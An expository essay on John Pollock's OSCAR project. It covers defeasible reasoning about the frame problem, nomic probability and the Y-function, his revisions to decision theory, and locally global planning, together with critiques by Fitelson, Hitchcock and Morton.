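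In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that presuming persistence is not enough. Suppose a gun is loaded and Jones is alive at time 20, and someone fires the gun at him at time 30. If the gun is loaded when it is fired, the shot kills him 10 steps later. Is Jones alive at time 50?

The obvious answer is that Jones is dead at time 50, but an agent that has only temporal projection must suspend judgment about whether the shooting killed him, because it has two arguments that rebut each other. One is that the gun was loaded at time 20, so it was presumably still loaded at time 30, and the shot killed Jones. The other is that Jones was alive at time 20, so by the same presumption he is still alive at time 50.

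Pollock added an undercutting defeater based on causal knowledge. If an event occurs under conditions in which it makes a fact stop being true, the agent should not project that fact past the event's effect. The shot therefore undercuts the projection of "Jones is alive". Nothing undercuts the projection of "the gun is loaded", because the agent knows of no event before time 30 that would unload it. When OSCAR runs the problem, it first concludes that Jones is alive, then works out that the gun is still loaded at time 30, and changes its answer.

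Pollock favoured one projection over the other because we think of the world as unfolding in time, so that what happens earlier determines what happens later. This works well for prediction, but it helps less if Jones turns up alive at time 50 and the agent has to work out what went wrong. Someone may have unloaded the gun, or it may have misfired, and the agent cannot tell which from the order of events.

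Pollock believed that OSCAR was the first working program to solve the frame problem in full generality. That is plausible for the logical problem, but many philosophers mean the broader problem of how an agent considers only what is relevant. OSCAR makes some progress on this because it projects a fact only when it needs to in order to answer a question. It still has to search its causal knowledge for anything that might have killed Jones, and an agent that knew as much as a person would have a lot to search.

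### Why not give everything a probability?

The best-known alternative to Pollock's approach is Bayesian epistemology, which describes an agent's opinions by assigning probabilities to propositions and updating them on evidence. Pollock argued that no real agent could store a complete assignment. With *n* simple propositions, there are 2^*n* ways for them to be true or false together, and in general the agent needs a probability for each. For 300 propositions, that is about 10^90 probabilities. Pollock cited estimates that the universe contains between 10^80 and 10^85 elementary particles.

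Bayesians usually reply that most propositions have little to do with one another. A Bayesian network, developed by Judea Pearl, records only the direct dependencies between propositions. If none of the 300 propositions depends directly on more than three others, the network needs at most 2,400 numbers (300 × 2³).

Pollock answered with an example of 300 numbered blocks on a table, half of them greasy. Pushing a block's button makes a robot arm try to remove it, which always works if the block is dry but only one time in ten if it is greasy. He argued that a network would have to store the chance of removing a given block separately for every set of blocks that might be on the table, which would again take more than 2^300 numbers. But the network can include whether each block is greasy. The result of each attempt then depends only on that block, and a running count of greasy blocks is enough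 to ensure that exactly half are greasy. A network can therefore describe the problem briefly, for the same reason that English can.

A Bayesian network shows how much an agent can save by assuming that two things are independent, but Pollock's better point is that the agent also needs some reason to assume it. Researchers often assume independence just because they see no connection between two things, and they tend to be apologetic about it.

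He also objected that Bayesians must give every necessary truth a probability of 1. If probability measures justification, everyone is then completely justified in believing every mathematical theorem, including unproved ones. Fitelson (2009), in *Pollock on probability in epistemology*, replied that the probability calculus requires this only for truths of simple sentence logic, such as "P or not P". Following a 1983 proposal by Daniel Garber, a Bayesian can treat "A entails B" as a single unanalyzed sentence, give it any probability, and separately require that B be certain given A and "A entails B". This allows an agent to be unsure of a theorem. Fitelson conceded that the agent must still be certain of every truth of sentence logic, and real people are not.

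Pollock's other complaint was that a Bayesian can't explain why people may reason from several uncertain premises without keeping track of their probabilities. Fitelson pointed out that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion never exceeds the sum of its premises' uncertainties. This limit is reassuring for two premises, but for the 100 measurements in Pollock's girder example, each with a one percent chance of error, it is 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing about the conclusion.

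### Filling in missing probabilities

Pollock used nomic probability, a law-like relation between properties, in place of degrees of belief. The probability that a certain make of coin lands heads concerns the tosses that the laws of nature allow, so it can be one half even if nobody ever tosses such a coin. Agents estimate these probabilities from what they observe and can be wrong about them.

An agent uses the statistical syllogism to move from a high probability to a belief about a particular thing. The rule needs a restriction, as the Nicod principle did after "grue". Suppose Ann was born in the first second of the twentieth century, which has no effect on her eyesight. She belongs to the group of people who were born in that second or are wearing rose-coloured glasses. Nearly everyone in the group is wearing the glasses, so things that look red to its members often aren't. If Ann could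 reason from any group she belongs to, her time of birth would give her a reason to distrust her eyes. Pollock required the properties to be "projectible", which rules out such mixtures, but he admitted that this was mainly "the label for a problem" and that nobody had a generally accepted theory of it.

Direct inference uses a general probability to estimate the probability of a single case. If 60 percent of patients with Bernard's symptoms have a certain disease, and the agent knows nothing else about him, it estimates a 0.6 probability that he has the disease. If the agent also knows the rate for a more specific group that includes him, it uses that rate instead. The agent may presume that further details are irrelevant until it has reason to think otherwise, so learning that Bernard was born on a Thursday leaves the estimate at 0.6.

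Now suppose Bernard tests positive on two tests. Among patients like him, the probability of disease is 0.8 given a positive result on the first test and 0.75 given a positive result on the second. You have no figure for patients who test positive on both. Direct inference supports 0.8 and 0.75 equally, and the two estimates defeat each other. The probability calculus does not help, because it allows any value from 0 to 1.

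Pollock's solution was the Y-function. If the two separate probabilities are *r* and *s*, and the probability before either test is *a*, the agent should expect the combined probability to be

Y(*r*, *s* : *a*) = *rs*(1 − *a*) / [*a*(1 − *r* − *s*) + *rs*]

For Bernard, this is (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.4) / [0.6 × (1 − 0.8 − 0.75) + 0.8 × 0.75] = 0.24/0.27, or about 0.889.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. Before the tests, the odds that Bernard has the disease are 1.5 to 1. The first test alone raises them to 4 to 1. The second alone doubles them to 3 to 1. Applying that doubling to the 4 to 1 from the first test gives 8 to 1, a probability of 0.889. A Bayesian who assumed that the tests err independently, both among sick patients and among healthy ones, would get the same answer. The function also gives the joint probability that Pollock needed for his two agreeing witnesses.

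Pollock added an argument that the agent is entitled to this assumption by default. He started with large finite populations and considered all the ways of arranging the groups that fit the three known proportions. As the population grows, the share of these arrangements in which the combined proportion is close to Y approaches 1. Pollock extended this result to nomic probabilities and concluded that the estimate is correct with probability 1.

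The estimate can still be wrong. Exceptions can exist even if their total probability is zero. More practically, the theorem is about all possible arrangements, and doctors do not pick their tests at random from these. If both tests detect the same antibody, they will tend to go wrong on the same patients, and the true figure might be close to 0.8. An agent that knows about the antibody has a defeater for the estimate, but one that doesn't know gets no warning. The theorem supports 0.889 as a reasonable guess for someone who knows of no connection between the tests, but we would need experience to tell how often such guesses are right in hospitals.

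Pollock extended the method beyond pairs of tests. He argued that for any finite, consistent set of linear constraints on the probabilities of some propositions and their combinations, there is a value the agent should expect for every other probability, and an algorithm to compute it. The agent can then store what it knows and work out the rest when needed. But the algorithm may be too slow for 300 propositions, and Pollock's objection to the Bayesians was the size of such problems.

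### What OSCAR could not do

Pollock described the finished part of OSCAR as the skeleton of an agent. It had no cameras or limbs, which he left to roboticists, and it still needed rules for carrying out plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that OSCAR has no direct way to handle intensional operators, phrases such as "Jones believes that" or "it is necessary that". The truth of a sentence that begins with one of these phrases depends on more than whether the rest of the sentence is true. OSCAR could perhaps handle some of them if they were translated into first-order logic, but Pollock does not seem to have tried this. The lack of a direct method is a serious gap for an agent that has to deal with people.

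According to the same article, Pollock tested OSCAR only on fairly simple paradoxes such as the lottery. OSCAR would be harder to use on puzzles with infinitely many steps, or on Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted what you will choose. People reason about such cases, so by Pollock's standard OSCAR did not yet contain a complete theory of human rationality.

Work on OSCAR stopped for a time after Pollock died in 2009. By 2018 Kevin O'Neill had got the program running again and made it available for download. The encyclopedia describes the first new experiments with it, in planning, as promising.

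## Choosing plans without looking for the best one

Once an agent has worked out what is likely to happen, it needs to know how much the possible outcomes are worth before it can decide what to do. Most decision theorists start from preferences. People can tell that they prefer a holiday to a new sofa, even though they can't introspect a number for the holiday's value. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage each proved that if someone's preferences cover enough gambles and satisfy certain axioms, those preferences determine a numerical scale of value.

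Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition* (2001), accepted this result but denied that an agent in a complex world could store its values as a ranking of situations. Suppose that 150 yes-or-no features matter to the agent. They combine in 2^150 ways, or about 10^45, and the ranking needs a place for each combination. Pollock cited an estimate that human memory holds around a billion bits. (His own counts of combinations are even higher, because they include some in which the same feature is both present and absent.)

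Numerical values take far less space than a ranking because the agent can add them. It stores one value for the presence of each feature and one for its absence, 300 in all, and calculates the value of a combination when it needs to. It needs extra entries only where features interact. For example, vanilla ice cream is worth much less just after a dill pickle. The agent can't add positions in a ranking this way. If you know only that you prefer the holiday to the sofa and the sofa to a bicycle, you can't work out whether you prefer the holiday to the sofa and the bicycle together.

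The argument shows that a ranking can't be the basic record of an agent's values. But economists can still use preferences as evidence of what people value, without assuming that anyone stores a complete list of their preferences.

### Liking a situation and liking a feature

A designer can't simply install the stored values in an agent. To value democracy, for example, an agent needs the concept of democracy, which requires knowing a good deal about the world. Pollock therefore looked for something simpler from which an agent could learn its values, and he found it by distinguishing two kinds of liking.

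A situation-liking is a feeling of satisfaction or dissatisfaction with one's current situation. It has no particular object, just as someone can be cheerful without being cheerful about anything. Hunger, pain and tiredness affect it from the start, and conditioning later allows beliefs to affect it too. A feature-liking is an attitude toward a type of situation, such as eating Greek food. Pollock suggested that people's feature-likings are their stored values. Ideally, each one matches the total situation-liking that the feature tends to cause over time.

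Feature-likings can therefore be wrong. Pollock described a woman who travels abroad for years and says she likes it, though she is bored, tired or frightened on every trip. She does have the feature-liking, but she should give it up because travel doesn't make her like her situation. The same criticism applies to desires, since people can want things they know they won't enjoy.

Pollock did not take situation-likings entirely at face value. He considered Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could make a physicist believe that he had discovered a unified theory. The physicist would be content, but Pollock thought this was no reason to enter the machine. He concluded that an agent should seek situations it would like if it were fully and accurately informed about them. This test gives the right answer about the machine but the wrong answer in other cases. A diner who knew everything happening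 in her stomach might not enjoy her dinner, but that hardly seems to make the dinner worth less.

People don't feel their satisfaction as a number, but Pollock thought they could do something like arithmetic with it. Just as they can see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either, they can tell that they like one thing a lot better than another. Hitchcock (1999), in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*, was surprised that the people he asked could easily rate how good they felt from 1 to 10. Pollock's sums require equal steps between ratings, but these answers don't establish that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. In *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, Hitchcock doubted the assumptions that Pollock had used in 1995 to construct a suitable scale.

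### Three repairs to decision theory

Classical decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the highest expected value. To find it, the agent multiplies the value *U* of each possible outcome *O* by the probability of that outcome given the action *A*, and adds up the results:

EV(*A*) = Σ *U*(*O*) × P(*O* | *A*)

In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock kept the idea of weighing values by probabilities but argued for three changes. The probabilities must be causal, the agent must account for the possibility that it may be unable to perform an action, and it must choose plans instead of single actions.

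Newcomb's problem shows why the kind of probability matters. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $990,000 by the formula above, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. But the money is already in place, so whatever the closed box holds, taking both gets you $1,000 more.

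Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because they count only what an action causes, not what it merely indicates. Pollock thought that the usual arguments on each side were incomplete, and that an agent should ask how the predictor makes the prediction. This led him to a form of causal decision theory that defines a causal probability from objective probabilities. His account of counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened) and his solution to the Yale shooting problem both used the idea that earlier events force later ones. In David Lewis's better-known account, counterfactuals depend instead on the possible worlds most similar overall to the actual one.

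The formula also assumes that the agent can do whatever it chooses. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) imagined someone offering you $10 to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 to wiggle your right one, which is paralysed and may not recover in time. Wiggling the right finger has the higher expected value, because the formula is calculated as if you will succeed. But if the chance of recovery is 5 percent, trying to wiggle it is worth only $5, so you should choose the left.

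Evaluating attempts instead of actions solves this case, but sometimes an agent can't even try. If someone burns a wooden block in front of you and then asks you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying. The obstacle is your belief that the block is gone, so you would be just as unable to try if the burning were a trick. Pollock therefore proposed this measure:

expected utility(*A*) = P(can try *A*) × [EV(try *A*) − EV(do nothing, given that one can try *A*)]

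The subtraction removes whatever the agent would get anyway. Suppose you will receive $10 whatever you do. One action would bring you another $10, but there is only a 50 percent chance that you will be able to try it. A second action would certainly bring you another $1. If you weight the total payoffs by these probabilities, the second action ranks higher, at $11 to $10. If you weight only the extra money, the first ranks higher, at $5 to $1, as it should.

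Pollock proved that this measure ranks actions in the same order as the ordinary expected values of policies of the form "try to do *A* if you can". A classical theorist can therefore accept the examples and say they show only that the options need a better description. Pollock did not object to this, provided the theorist admits that the options are no longer ordinary actions such as going to a movie.

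His remaining change was to judge actions in groups. In *Against Optimality* (2006), Pollock described an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Suppose that moving the gold alone is worth 10, moving the silver alone is worth 9, and moving both on one trip is worth 14 after subtracting the expected damage to the truck's springs. An agent that compares single trips will overload the truck. But if it has time for two trips, it can get 19 by moving the metals separately, so taking the gold alone is a good idea only because the agent will come back for the silver.

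### Why there is usually no best plan

Pollock argued that a rule of comparing whole plans and adopting the one with the highest expected value would forbid almost every plan. Suppose a robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices, and delivery is worth 10 at office 1 and 8 at office 2. The robot could also recharge its battery afterward, which is worth another 5. Delivering to office 2 and recharging is then worth 13, which is more than delivering to office 1 alone. Delivering to office 1 and recharging is worth 15, and a plan that adds a further errand is worth even more. An agent can nearly always add another goal, so nearly every plan has a better alternative.

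Pollock argued against excluding rival plans that add unrelated goals, because the best plan in the truck example also combines two unrelated deliveries. Excluding such combinations would bring back the wrong answer in that example.

Another possible solution is to compare only universal plans, which specify what the agent should do in every situation for the rest of its existence. No one can extend such a plan, but there are far too many possible situations for anyone to construct one. Pollock makes a similar argument against storing a complete set of probabilities.

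Pollock returned to the 300 greasy blocks to show that even a small problem can cause this trouble. The agent now earns $100 for each block it removes and pays $2 for each push of a button. It has 300 turns, and between turns it can pay $1 to look at the table. Since half the blocks are greasy, a first push succeeds 55 percent of the time and is worth 0.55 × 100 − 2 = $53. A block that doesn't move must be greasy, so a second push has a one in ten chance of working and is worth only $8. The best plan is therefore to push each button once and never look, for an expected total of 300 × 53 = $15,900.

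Pollock reported that everyone he asked found this plan quickly. Yet each block can be on or off the table and greasy or dry, so the world has 2^600 (about 10^180) possible states. None of the planning programs he had surveyed could solve the problem, and most could not even represent it.

The example is a strong objection to planners that work through possible states one by one, but a weaker objection to looking for the best plan, because a best plan exists here and people find it easily. A program could find it too if it detected that the blocks are interchangeable and tracked only the number of unpushed buttons. Pollock accepted that such shortcuts help in well-behaved worlds, but he thought it preposterous to expect them to produce a universal plan for the real world.

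### Improving the plan one has

Pollock's alternative starts from the small plans that agents actually make, which he called local plans. The agent merges all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a master plan, which is much smaller than a universal plan. For example, thirty ten-step plans give a master plan of 300 instructions, which leaves open what to do in situations the instructions don't cover.

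The agent then judges any change by the difference it makes to the whole. If *M* is the master plan, *C* a proposed change, and *M*Δ*C* the master plan after the change, the marginal expected value is

MEV(*C*, *M*) = EV(*M*Δ*C*) − EV(*M*)

Pollock's rule, which he called locally global planning, is that it is rational to make the change exactly when this number is positive. Suppose the agent with the truck has already planned to carry everything on one trip, and then realizes it has time for two. The change deletes the old plan and adds two new ones. Its marginal expected value is 19 − 14 = 5, so the agent should make it. The deletion matters because a robot truck that found a cheaper gas station and only added a stop there to its existing plans would plan to fill the same tank twice.

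The rule also solves the problem of the two offices. The robot can adopt the plan to visit office 1 because this is better than doing nothing, even though better plans exist. It can add the recharging later. The agent never stops looking for improvements, and when the time comes to act, it follows the best master plan it has.

By itself, the rule gives little guidance about which changes to consider or how long to consider them. An agent could follow it faithfully while spending the afternoon on tiny improvements to its lunch. Pollock acknowledged that a complete theory would have to explain how agents select changes, and he offered a tentative account that depends on four assumptions:

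1. The rough plans an agent first thinks of usually have positive expected value.
2. The value of two plans together is ordinarily the sum of their separate values.
3. The agent can find the exceptions with a feasible amount of reasoning.
4. It can often repair a conflict between plans without starting again.

Pollock defended the second assumption by presuming that further details are irrelevant and, similarly, that one thing does not cause another. An agent can then reasonably add the values of two plans until it finds that they interact. The third assumption is harder to defend, because thirty plans form 435 pairs and some conflicts appear only when three or more plans are combined. Pollock said it remained to be seen whether an agent could search for such conflicts efficiently.

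### Working backwards from a goal

The first assumption depends on how the agent makes plans. Choosing actions at random would rarely produce a good one, so Pollock favoured goal-regression planning, in which the agent starts from something it wants and works backwards. To feed a cat, for example, it needs to put food in front of the cat. To do that, it needs food in a bowl, and for that it needs an open can. It continues until it reaches conditions that already hold. A plan made this way achieves something valuable, so it is probably worth adopting unless its drawbacks are too great.

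When a goal has several parts, the plans for those parts can interfere with each other. Suppose an agent wants to paint both a ceiling and the ladder it will stand on. It can plan each job separately, but if it paints the ladder first, it won't be able to climb it. Planning researchers call it a threat when a step in one plan undoes a condition that another step needs. To avoid the threat here, the agent only has to paint the ceiling first.

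Most planning programs looked for threats in lists of each action's effects that a person had written in advance. Pollock objected that nobody can know which effects to list without knowing how the agent will solve the problem. For example, feeding a cat makes it slightly heavier, which matters only if the cat is balanced on a board that is about to break. He wanted the agent to work out the relevant effects for itself while it planned. But in first-order logic, no procedure can always determine whether a threat exists. OSCAR therefore assumes that there is none and withdraws the plan if it finds one, just as it withdraws a belief when it finds a defeater.

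Pollock built a planner of this kind. By his description, it constructs plans in roughly the same way as UCPOP, a well-known planning program of the 1990s, but it uses defeasible reasoning, so it avoids the restrictions on what such lists can express. It searches for plans that achieve their goals but does not weigh their values and probabilities. The part that would do this was still unfinished in 2008, so Pollock never put locally global planning to his own test.

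Pollock also claimed that existing planning methods could not, even in principle, scale up to the real world. Agents based on large language models now plan in settings that nobody has fully described to them. Their success does not refute this claim, because their makers did not build them by scaling up the planners he criticized. It does count against his view that researchers had to work out the correct theory of rational choice before they could build such an agent.

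### Good enough, or the best program?

Locally global planning resembles the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which an agent sets a threshold and accepts the first option that reaches it. Pollock saw two differences. If the threshold for the truck is 12, a satisficer accepts the single trip at 14 and stops looking, while Pollock's agent switches to two trips when it thinks of them. If the threshold is 20, the satisficer rejects both plans, while Pollock's agent adopts the better one for now. Simon, however, allowed the threshold to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not, which makes the contrast less sharp.

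The philosopher Christopher Cherniak proposed a standard of minimal rationality in the 1980s. To count as rational on his view, an agent must draw some, but not necessarily all, of the useful conclusions that follow from its beliefs and desires. Pollock agreed that no one can draw every conclusion, but he wanted rules for what an agent should do next.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell kept the idea of an optimum but applied it to the agent's program. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the environments the agent will face. Pollock's argument against optimal plans doesn't apply to this proposal. An agent can always add another errand to a plan, but a machine with a fixed memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be optimal. Finding an optimal program may be hopeless, and which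 programs are optimal depends on the environments one expects. But we can still use this standard to ask whether a program that follows Pollock's rule would do better than its competitors.

Pollock defended his procedures one at a time, arguing that each makes good use of limited resources. In a review of *Thinking about Acting*, Adam Morton replied that a combination of maximally efficient procedures may not itself be maximally efficient. Pollock's agent calculates carefully about small plans and gives much less scrutiny to the general direction of its life. Morton described this as "something vaguely like satisficing" around a more detailed optimization. An agent might do better with rougher calculations and more thought about its general direction. Pollock gave no argument that his balance between the two is the right one, and it is hard to see how he could have without comparing whole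 agents.

Morton also pointed out that people make mistakes, and that a procedure which saves memory and time may be harder to follow correctly. This isn't a problem for a program that executes its instructions reliably. For people, Pollock could answer that they imagine the possible results of a plan and let a quick, inflexible module combine them into an overall impression, instead of working through the formulas. That would make the theory easier to follow, but people couldn't tell directly whether they were following it.

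### An agent on its own

Hitchcock's main objections in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* include that Pollock's 1995 model is solipsistic, because it makes no provision for discussion with other agents, and unsocial, because its agent can't belong to a family, company or country that makes decisions as a group. OSCAR can treat testimony as evidence, as it does with witnesses who disagree, but that doesn't enable it to make decisions jointly with others. Two people who share a truck, for example, need a plan that both accept, and a rule for improving one agent's master plan doesn't give them a way to reach it.

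Hitchcock also called the model egoistic. Pollock's agent can care about others. For example, a parent may like a situation less because the baby is ill. But under the model, it isn't irrational for a parent to be indifferent to the baby's health. "Morally speaking," Hitchcock wrote, "Pollock's 'rational agent' is a monster." Pollock could reply that he was describing only rationality, and that a rational person can be wicked. That reply is reasonable for a theory of how to choose means to one's ends. But Pollock wanted to build a person, and his account of likings gives a designer no reason to prefer a kind agent to a cruel one.
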